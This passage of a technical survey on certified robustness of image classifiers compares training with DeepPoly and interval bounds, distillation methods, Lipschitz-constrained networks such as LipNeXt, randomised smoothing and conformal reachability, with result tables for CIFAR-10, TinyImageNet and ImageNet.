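With smoothing, DeepPoly was the better choice for training at small radii, though smoothing explains only part of its advantage. On the CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters, DeepPoly was already almost eight points ahead of intervals at 2/255 without smoothing, and smoothing added another 1.7 points. Intervals stayed ahead at large radii. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes so many neurons unstable that the network needs the stronger restraint that interval training imposes. Starting DeepPoly training from interval-trained weights raised its result at 8/255 from 25.3% to 29.3%,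 roughly level with intervals.

Computation limits training with tight relaxations, just as it limits verification. The networks with the highest certified accuracy have about 17 million parameters, and Balauca and colleagues could not train one of that size with DeepPoly because computing the bounds at every training step is too slow. Smoothing with RGS is not the obstacle, since it only doubles the computation.

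PGPE could in principle train with PRIMA's joint constraints, because it needs only the value of the loss. Balauca and colleagues suggest this for very small networks but do not test it. In their closest experiment, replacing DeepPoly with α-CROWN on a network of 1,100 parameters raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15%. Mao and colleagues also propose training methods suited to multi-neuron relaxations.

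### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

The most successful methods for ReLU networks combine a small amount of interval loss with adversarial training. In MTL-IBP, the loss is

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

For α below 1, this is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee remains sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Two methods published in 2026 train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the student learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean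 ones. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

The table compares the results as percentages. The teachers come from Melis and colleagues, and the CC-Dist figures are means over six training runs.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
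|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | 0 of 10 images |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | 0 of 10 images |
| | CC-Dist | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | SortNet | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial teacher | 46.8 | 33.2 | 0 of 10 images |
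| | CC-Dist | 43.9 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

CC-Dist and the best of the networks tested in full for the 2026 competition benchmark came within one percentage point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, it reached only 59.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, though they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

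Ten images are also too few to measure a teacher's certified accuracy. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images each. Their certified accuracy was 1.2% and 0% on CIFAR-10 but 17.4% on TinyImageNet, where the student reached 32.6% on the same images.

For the students, the verifier is no longer the main limit on certified accuracy. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is within 3.3 points of its accuracy under attack at 2/255 and within 0.9 points at 8/255, so a perfect verifier could add no more than that. The larger loss occurs in training, since AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is 9 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 20 points below at 8/255. To raise certified accuracy much further, better relaxations would have to improve training or make it possible to certify networks that lose less accuracy.

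SortNet, the most successful network at 8/255, does not use ReLUs or need a relaxation. Its architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. At the smaller radii it does much worse than the ReLU networks, with 56.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet.

### Deterministic guarantees on ImageNet

The largest dataset in De Palma's experiments is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. CC-Dist classified 28.6% of these images correctly and certified 14.1% at 1/255, with up to ten minutes of verification per image. For full-size ImageNet, the deterministic results come from networks designed to limit how much a change in the input can change the output.

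Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such a limit gives a certificate. If moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14. The calculation takes a single run of the network. Every ReLU network has a finite L, but multiplying its layers' limits usually gives a value so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. The network therefore has to be built and trained to keep L small.

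*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with layers that preserve or shrink distances. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and absolute values in place of ReLUs. It also shifts parts of the image sideways to mix neighbouring positions. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reported the first deterministic guarantees on ImageNet, and *LipNeXt* scaled the approach to two billion parameters. One network certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Another, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% with an accuracy of 41.0%.

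These radii limit the length of the whole change, so a change spread across every input value must be very small at each one. A full-size image has 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Changing every value by one brightness step, or 1/255, produces a change of length √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is outside both radii. If every value changes equally, a radius of 1 allows only about two thirds of a step each, and 36/255 allows less than a tenth. The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes, since a radius of 1 allows one colour value to go from its minimum to its maximum. No deterministic method in these studies certifies a substantial share of full-size ImageNet at even 1/255 per colour value.

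Increasing the size of these networks improved their certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, however, Hu and colleagues found that a larger network needed extra training images to improve at every radius. Their results show that a network with billions of parameters can still be certified if its architecture keeps the bound tight.

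### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty but works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent for each input value. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if the winning class has probability p > 1/2, this vote cannot change within the Euclidean radius

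R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from the worst possible division of the noisy copies between the classes. A region bounded by a flat surface loses its share of the copies fastest as the image moves towards the boundary, compared with any other region that starts with the same share p. At distance d from the surface, the share is Φ(d/σ). It falls to one half when the image reaches the surface, so the vote is safe up to d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 and p = 0.99 gives 0.58.

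The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. It used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to bound p, allowing an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies are assigned the chosen class, the lower bound on p is 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80. With 1,000 copies the limit would be 0.62, and with 100,000 it would be 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, which also makes the images harder to classify.

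The cost depends only on the number of copies and the time to classify each one, not on the number of unstable neurons, so smoothing can use much larger and more accurate networks. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, using a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. *LipNeXt* certified a smaller share at 36/255, less than a third of that radius.

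The figures are not directly comparable with a verifier's certified accuracy, for several reasons:

- Each certificate may be wrong with a small probability. At 0.001 per image, up to ten wrong certificates are expected among 10,000.
- The radius is Euclidean. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, a radius of 0.25 covers a change of only about 1.15/255 to every value. On full-size ImageNet, 0.5 covers about a third of a brightness step.
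- The guarantee applies to the vote. The original network may still have an adversarial example within the radius, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for every prediction, which Brau and colleagues count among the method's main drawbacks.

### Conformal reachability

NNV used another probabilistic method for some large networks in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as based on conformal prediction and say that it scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's other methods. Basic conformal prediction runs the network on random inputs from the allowed set, measures how far each output is from a reference value, and sets a limit that nearly all of these distances fall within. With 999 samples, for example, if the limit is the 990th smallest distance, the distance for a new random input has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

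This is a much weaker guarantee than randomised smoothing gives, where only the estimate of p depends on chance. If that estimate is right, no change within the radius alters the vote, even one chosen by an attacker. The conformal limit covers only inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples. If adversarial examples fill a millionth of the allowed set, 999 random samples will miss them all 99.9% of the time, but an attack that follows the network's gradients may find one quickly.
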